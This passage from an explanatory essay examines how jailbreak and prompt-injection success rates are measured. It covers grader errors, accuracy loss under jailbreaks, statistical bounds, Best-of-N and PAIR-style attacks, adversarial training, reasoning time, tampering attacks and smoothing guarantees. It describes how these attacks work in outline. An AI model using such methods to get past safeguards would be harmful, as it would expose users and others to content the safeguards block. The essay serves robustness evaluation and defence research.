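*Refused* is 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is vague (0.25) and only half convincing (0.5) scores 0.375, whereas phrase matching would give it 1. Souly and colleagues built both this grader and the test in which it performed best, but the HarmBench classifier, which other researchers built, agreed with the labellers nearly as well.

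Newer graders still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The harder set has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal, and people judged 73 to be real jailbreaks. The best grader, JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, wrongly counted 3.9% of the rest as jailbreaks. About a third of the successes counted by JailbreakBench's grader were false (64.7% precision).

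The effect on the success rate is smaller than that suggests. Mu's percentages imply that this grader counted 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed 18 others. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, compared with the 22% people found. The two kinds of mistake partly cancelled by luck, and they might not on another model or attack. Mu also ran five of the six graders on one shared open model instead of the models their designers used, so the original versions may do better or worse.

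### Jailbroken answers that are wrong

Even a grader that agrees with people may credit an answer that is detailed, confident and wrong, because few labellers can check instructions for making a weapon. Souly and colleagues tested indirectly whether jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests given to Dolphin, a model that complies without a jailbreak, and to 171 harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best stopped aligned models from refusing tended to lower the quality of the answers.

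Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage by making models refuse questions with known answers. In one version they instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics, which it then did in more than 99% of cases. They attacked it with eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

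Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only replies that were not refusals, so a weak attack isn't penalized twice for being refused. The model originally answered 93.9% of grade-school word problems correctly. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, cut that accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. A grader that looked only for refusals would have counted the wrong solutions as successes too.

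The model lost no accuracy under an attack that added a contrary instruction, and it lost little under many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The refusal training itself therefore doesn't cause the loss. The size of the loss also didn't follow the success rate. GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR, succeeded about equally often on the word problems but reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

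Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that came from a developer's own training. They reworded word problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them, and it refused 92.8%. They kept only problems the model could solve when reworded about harmless, unusual subjects such as unicorns, to make sure that rewording alone had not made the problems unsolvable. The PAIR and TAP attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

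How much wrong answers matter depends on what the success rate is used for. If a model tries to explain how to make a weapon and gets it wrong, its alignment has still failed, because it didn't refuse. Someone estimating how much a jailbreak helps a criminal would need to subtract the wrong answers. A loss of accuracy measured on arithmetic also may not carry over to tasks such as writing threats, which have no single correct answer.

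### What a run of failures can rule out

A measured success rate can also be too low, for instance because of how the software picks the model's reply. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model complies, and the model gives refusal a 97% probability and compliance 3%. Software that always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy generation, will produce a refusal every time, and the tester will record a success rate of 0%. Software that samples tokens by their probability will produce compliance in about three replies out of a hundred, so a user who keeps trying will probably get it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) therefore recommends replacing greedy generation with estimates over the whole distribution of replies.

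Sampling raises the question of how many replies are enough. As with the random guesses on GPT-2, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce n straight failures at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 attempts without a success, the bound is 2.95%. That sounds low until someone tries more often. A success chance of 0.1% per attempt is well inside the bound, and 100 attempts would miss it 90% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts it gives

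1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of 2.95% per attempt, at which an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. They are also compatible with the attacker never succeeding. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

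The number of targets also limits precision, but here the error can go in either direction. Souly and colleagues calculate that with 313 requests, a score near 0.5 is accurate to about ±0.05 at 90% confidence. With the 50 requests that many jailbreak papers use, the margin is about ±0.12. If none of the 50 succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is 5.8%. Repeated requests make a benchmark effectively smaller. In AdvBench, for example, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb.

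These bounds apply to one attack on one kind of request. They assume attempts are random draws, and they do not limit what a better search would find.

### Ten thousand attempts per request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that relies on repetition. The attack makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, collects one reply, grades it, and repeats until a reply is harmful or it reaches a limit of N attempts. It uses no gradients, scores or memory of earlier attempts. On 159 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% when asked once in plain words. Best-of-N raised this to 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. The rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0% to 50%. Best-of-N also succeeded on 52% of requests against Circuit Breakers, which GCG had rarely broken in another test.

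Part of the gain comes from repetition. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 times unaltered worked on about 19% of requests, judging from the ratio that Hughes and colleagues report, while sending 500 altered versions worked on 68%. The alterations help even when the model always picks the most probable token, because each altered prompt can lead to a different reply. At that setting, success fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the prompts that worked were unreliable, producing a harmful reply about 30% of the time when sent again with ordinary sampling.

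The formula for independent attempts cannot predict these curves from a single average, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same chance per attempt, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.5%, and nearly every request would have succeeded long before 10,000 attempts. The actual rate at 10,000 was 78%. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, the average chance of success is 1% per attempt. If every request has exactly that chance, about 63 will succeed within 100 attempts each. If ten requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, ten will succeed within 100 attempts each, and further attempts will not add any more.

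Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law instead:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

A power law with a and b fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent change in the curve at large N to the limited size of the datasets. It also cites work from 2026 that assumes the chance of success varies across requests and extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000. Whichever curve is right, a tester can report how the success rate grows with N instead of the rate at a single N.

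All of this requires attempts that differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if neither the prompt nor the target has any randomness, N attempts are one attempt recorded N times. It suggests checking for this by counting the distinct replies per request and dividing by N. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

### Repetition also multiplies grading mistakes

Repeated attempts give the grader more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model never complies, but the grader marks one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful. An attack that makes up to 1,000 attempts per request, stopping at the first reply marked harmful, will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests. A model that complied with 0.1% of attempts would produce the same rate under an error-free grader, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

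Trying many attacks has the same effect. None of Souly and colleagues' 37 jailbreaks scored above 0.74 on GPT-4o, but choosing the best one for each request raised the score to 0.95. Most of that gain is probably real, since different jailbreaks suit different requests. Some of it may come from picking replies that the grader overrated.

Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply that the automatic grader marked as harmful and removed the false positives. This corrected the overcount but introduced a smaller undercount. The search had already stopped at some of those false positives, so the corrected figures count these requests as failures even though the attack never used its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent ceiling in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this undercount.

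### What a reported rate must state

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, records an attack result only together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the attempt budget, and keeps a narrower claim when these are missing. The mistakes above suggest a somewhat longer list:

- The targets: how many requests, from which benchmark, how the researchers chose them, and how often the model complies without any attack.
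- The attempts per target, including restarts and the number of different attacks, and whether one success is enough.
- The compute, in model runs or operations, since a rate from 20,000 evaluations and one from 256,000 measure different attacks.
- The sampling: greedy or random replies, the temperature, and how many replies per prompt. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* adds the chat template, the tokenization and any compression of the model's weights, all of which can shift the rate noticeably.
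- The grader, its instructions and its threshold, with its error rate on replies like the ones in the test.
- The human checks: who read which replies, and whether they also read some that the grader had marked as failures.

The reporting of the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet meets this list fairly well. Hughes and colleagues name the 159 requests, the limit of 10,000 attempts and the temperature of 1, and give the rate for plain requests. They also state the cost, for example $9 for the 100-attempt version on GPT-4o. GPT-4o graded the replies with HarmBench's instructions, and people checked every reply it marked as harmful. There were up to 1.6 million replies, so nobody could have read all the ones it did not mark as harmful.

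The 78% could be too high. Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant information, even incomplete, although they say most successful replies were comprehensive. They did not measure whether the scrambled prompts made the answers less accurate. With a sample of 159 requests, the figure also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

A measured rate can also be too low, and this error is larger, at least when the question is how many requests have an adversarial input that works. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by a further 20%, to 94% if the increase is relative or 98% if it is in percentage points. Best-of-N alone had therefore missed working inputs for at least 16% of the requests. The test that asked each question once gave a rate of only 0.6%, so it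 had missed far more.

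## What evidence is there that some robustness to text attacks is real?

Weak attacks explain many low success rates, but the same attack, with the same budget and grader, often does much better against one model than another, as ARCA did against LLaMA compared with Vicuna. That difference must come from the models. Adversarial inputs are either rarer in the more resistant model or harder for that attack to find. Attacks have also improved a lot since 2023, so if some newer models still take more work to break, part of their resistance is real.

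A comparison under one attack is still weak evidence, because another attack may reverse the ranking. Cygnet looked more robust than Circuit Breakers until people attacked both. Measuring how the effort an attack requires grows when the defender makes a specific change, such as enlarging the model, training it on attacks or giving it more time to reason, is more informative.

### Model size and adversarial training

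Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured both attack and defence by the number of arithmetic operations they took. They tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. A program can then check whether an attack succeeded, and even the smallest models do most of these tasks well. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to each text, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model had classified the unaltered text correctly.

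Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Howe and colleagues used only two to ten GCG steps in these tests to keep the success rates from all ending up near 100%, so the figures are useful only for comparing models.

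In the one test that Howe and colleagues ran on chat models, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. They think this is because the developers had given those models safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also ran GCG on Qwen2.5 chat models, and reports that larger models take more computation to attack but are not necessarily harder to jailbreak to the same degree. Some of the extra computation is needed just to run the larger model. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 times as many operations per candidate as one with 0.5 billion, even if the search takes the same number of steps.

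Adversarial training had a much larger effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the current version of a classifier, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from both the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

Adversarial training on the spam task took little computation. Before it, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used about ten times as much computation as that one attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender does this training once, and the model is then harder for every later attacker to break.

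Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. The relationship was roughly

A = c × Dˢ

where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's computation for one text, and c is a constant. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by a factor of only about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would gain ground. Larger models started from a better position, though, and if that trend continues beyond the sizes tested, attacking a large, adversarially trained model will eventually require more computation than defending it. That is an extrapolation, and a better search than GCG would lower A for every model.

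Adversarial training also made the models more robust to attacks that weren't used in training. Training used at most 64 steps of GCG, and the models became more resistant to 128 steps and to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix token by token. But when Howe and colleagues moved the optimized tokens from the end of the text to the beginning, the robustness did not reliably carry over at any model size. Adversarial training on images covers a fixed range of permitted changes, while a text attacker can put tokens in a position that training didn't cover.

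### More time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can let it write more of them by using more computation per answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of its own models, varied the amount of computation o1-preview and o1-mini used for these steps, without training the models against the attacks.

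Zaremba and colleagues asked a model to solve mathematics problems and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker wrote that text, trying to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For any fixed attacker budget, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

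The researchers also attacked with soft tokens, which gradient descent can adjust freely. Longer reasoning still helped the defender in nearly all tasks, but enough unrestricted soft tokens brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Restricting the soft tokens to the usual length of an embedding weakened the attack, but the researchers were less confident that this attack couldn't be improved, because the restriction makes optimization harder. Long reasoning may also make optimization harder, because the attack raises the probability of one sampled chain of reasoning followed by the wrong answer, and the model may reason differently the next time.

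On harmful requests, longer reasoning made o1 models more resistant to a fixed collection of 35 published jailbreaks, but an attacking program that could rewrite each request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted general information as a successful attack even when OpenAI's rules allowed the model to give it. If they are right, the second test doesn't show whether the models were robust.

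Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They had to find 20 working prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
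| 5 | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. This is a real gain in robustness, but a small one against an attacker who can make 23 attempts. With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At most levels, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning than on typical answers, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

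*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) reports that extra reasoning also makes open models more robust, but only if the attacker cannot read the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. This is plausible because a longer text gives the model more chances to write something harmful before it reaches a safe answer.

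*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust benefit more than less robust ones. In its tests, extra reasoning also helped less robust models when the attacker was limited to smaller perturbations. Reasoning time is therefore a poor substitute for training against attacks, though it may increase the benefit of that training.

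### Repeated attempts on frontier models

Developers usually publish a safety document, called a system card, with each major new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards report how often prompt injection succeeds after one attempt and after many, which is much more useful than a single rate. The figures below are Anthropic's own. VentureBeat quotes those for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8 in coding, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes those for the IPI benchmark.

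| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | not listed | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | not listed |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 2.09% | not listed |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
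| Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

After 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eight and ten times the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5. Differences this large on the same benchmark are hard to attribute to a weak attack alone. But Anthropic published the comparison, and a model trained on similar attacks will do better on such a benchmark than one that wasn't, though it may not be more robust to new kinds of attack.

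Measured robustness depends as much on the attacker and the setting as on the model. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 14 times as often in the adaptive coding test as on the IPI benchmark. Opus 4.6 never failed in one setting and failed most of the time in another.

Success rates after many attempts also give some evidence of resistance. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 operating a computer had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded within 200 attempts, but only 78.6% did. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows the same pattern in an older model, with success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99% after 100. The model may be robust in the remaining cases, or the attacker may have run out of ideas. The automated search by Nasr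 and colleagues also tended to stall after 100 to 200 queries, so a success rate that levels off there doesn't prove that no attack exists.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers would try, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Willison (2026) draws a similar conclusion from 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. He thinks developers' training does make these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

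### Expert time to find a jailbreak

Some of the best evidence from outside the developers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not have to find a new one for each request.

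However, finding a successful attack now takes longer. For requests about biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. Skilled people are still among the strongest attackers on text, and the experts probably had more experience and knew more techniques when they attacked the newer model. A weak search algorithm or a poor target phrase can't easily explain why they took so much longer.

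The increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. It also reflects everything a developer puts around a model, which can include filters on inputs and outputs, so it does not show how much harder the model itself became to jailbreak. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user but is not much for an organized group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer blocks it.

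### Testing a model by altering it

All of these tests may have missed an attack that works. Testers can reduce that risk by giving themselves more power than any user would have. In a model tampering attack, they change the model's weights or internal activations instead of only choosing the input. Engineers follow the same principle when they test a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it.

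Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they or others had trained to forget hazardous biology. They measured each version's remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores about 25%. They ran five input attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt, and six tampering attacks. Some of the tampering attacks disturbed the model's embeddings or activations, one removed some of its weights, and others fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a few examples.

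| Version | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, had removed the knowledge almost completely, since the best of these attacks raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Tampering brought accuracy to 66%, nearly the original level. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Only TAR mostly resisted fine-tuning, but its models had become so bad at writing fluent text that Che and colleagues did not consider this much of an achievement.

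Tampering attacks were also a fairly good guide to how well input attacks could do. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. AISI then contributed an input attack whose details were unknown to the researchers who had built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Several of the milder tampering attacks tended to succeed on the same versions as the input attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst result of the input attacks from four other attacks, adding tampering attacks to the set raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

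This evidence is strongest for knowledge that models were trained to forget, where an attack has something definite to recover. Che and colleagues also tested models trained to refuse harmful requests, but only nine of them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but there was no reliable correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked. All the models were variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model.

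A failed tampering attack is more informative than a successful one. If a model still cannot answer hazardous questions after being fine-tuned to do so, a typed message is unlikely to succeed. This is not guaranteed, because AISI's attack beat fine-tuning on five versions. A successful tampering attack shows that the model still has the ability, but not that any text a user could type would bring it out. Similarly, the image attacks on Vicuna did not prove that harmful text inputs existed.

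### What a proof would look like

A proof of robustness would have to cover every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. Without one, a tester could still make a strong case by showing that the attack finds planted solutions in the same model, that outsiders with large budgets fail to break it, and that tampering also fails.

Randomized smoothing can guarantee robustness to small changes. Zaremba and colleagues describe it as taking a consensus of the outputs for many randomly altered copies of the input. In a simplified version for text, a program blanks out each token in each copy of a message with probability *b*. A detector then examines the copies and blocks the message if it flags more than half of them. For example, if it flags 99% of the copies of a harmful request, it blocks the request.

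An attacker now replaces *k* of the tokens. With probability bᵏ, all of the replaced tokens are blank, and the copy is identical to one made from the original request. The replacement can only affect the remaining copies. Even if the attacker's tokens fool the detector on every one of those, the share of flagged copies is at least

0.99 − (1 − bᵏ)

If b = 0.9 and k = 6, this is 0.99 − 0.47 = 0.52, which is more than half. So no choice of six replacement tokens can get this request past the detector, however good the search. With seven tokens the bound drops to 0.47, and the guarantee no longer holds.

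For this guarantee, the detector has to recognize the request from a tenth of its tokens, and the operator has to run it on many copies of each message. If the program blanks out only half the tokens, the bound for a single replacement is already 0.49, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one replaced token. To cover 20 replaced tokens, as many as GCG usually optimizes, the program would have to blank out about 97% of the message, which leaves one token of a 30-token request. A detector that flags a request based on one token will also flag many harmless messages. A similar trade-off probably explains why Chen and colleagues could guarantee only about two tokens for their detector.

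Zaremba and colleagues point out that defenders also have to choose random changes that match the attacks they expect. Blanking out tokens gives a guarantee against an attacker who replaces a few tokens, but not against one who rewords the whole request.

### Prompts that must exist

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The probability of the behaviour increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes harmful replies rare but still possible would therefore never make a model safe against every prompt.

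A simple model illustrates why length helps. Suppose a language model writes like a mixture of two authors, one harmless and one harmful, and the harmful one has a weight of 0.1%. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which author is writing. If the attacker can write sentences that are twice as likely to come from the harmful author, each one doubles the odds:

odds after n sentences = (0.001 / 0.999) × 2ⁿ

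The probability of the harmful author is about 50% after 10 sentences and 99.9% after 20. If alignment training made this author a million times rarer, the attacker would need to write only about 20 more sentences.

The illustration assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that the attacker can always add sentences that favour the harmful part. Training might make either assumption false, for example by making the model refuse whichever author it seems to be imitating. A limit on message length can also keep the prompt too short for the odds to shift far enough, and the theorem does not rule out robustness within such a limit.

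An adversarial prompt can exist and still be hard to find. Anyone could guess an encryption key in principle, for example, but the search would take too long for any computer. No one has proved that finding adversarial prompts for aligned models is similarly hard, so the best available estimate of the difficulty is the effort that the strongest known attacks require.
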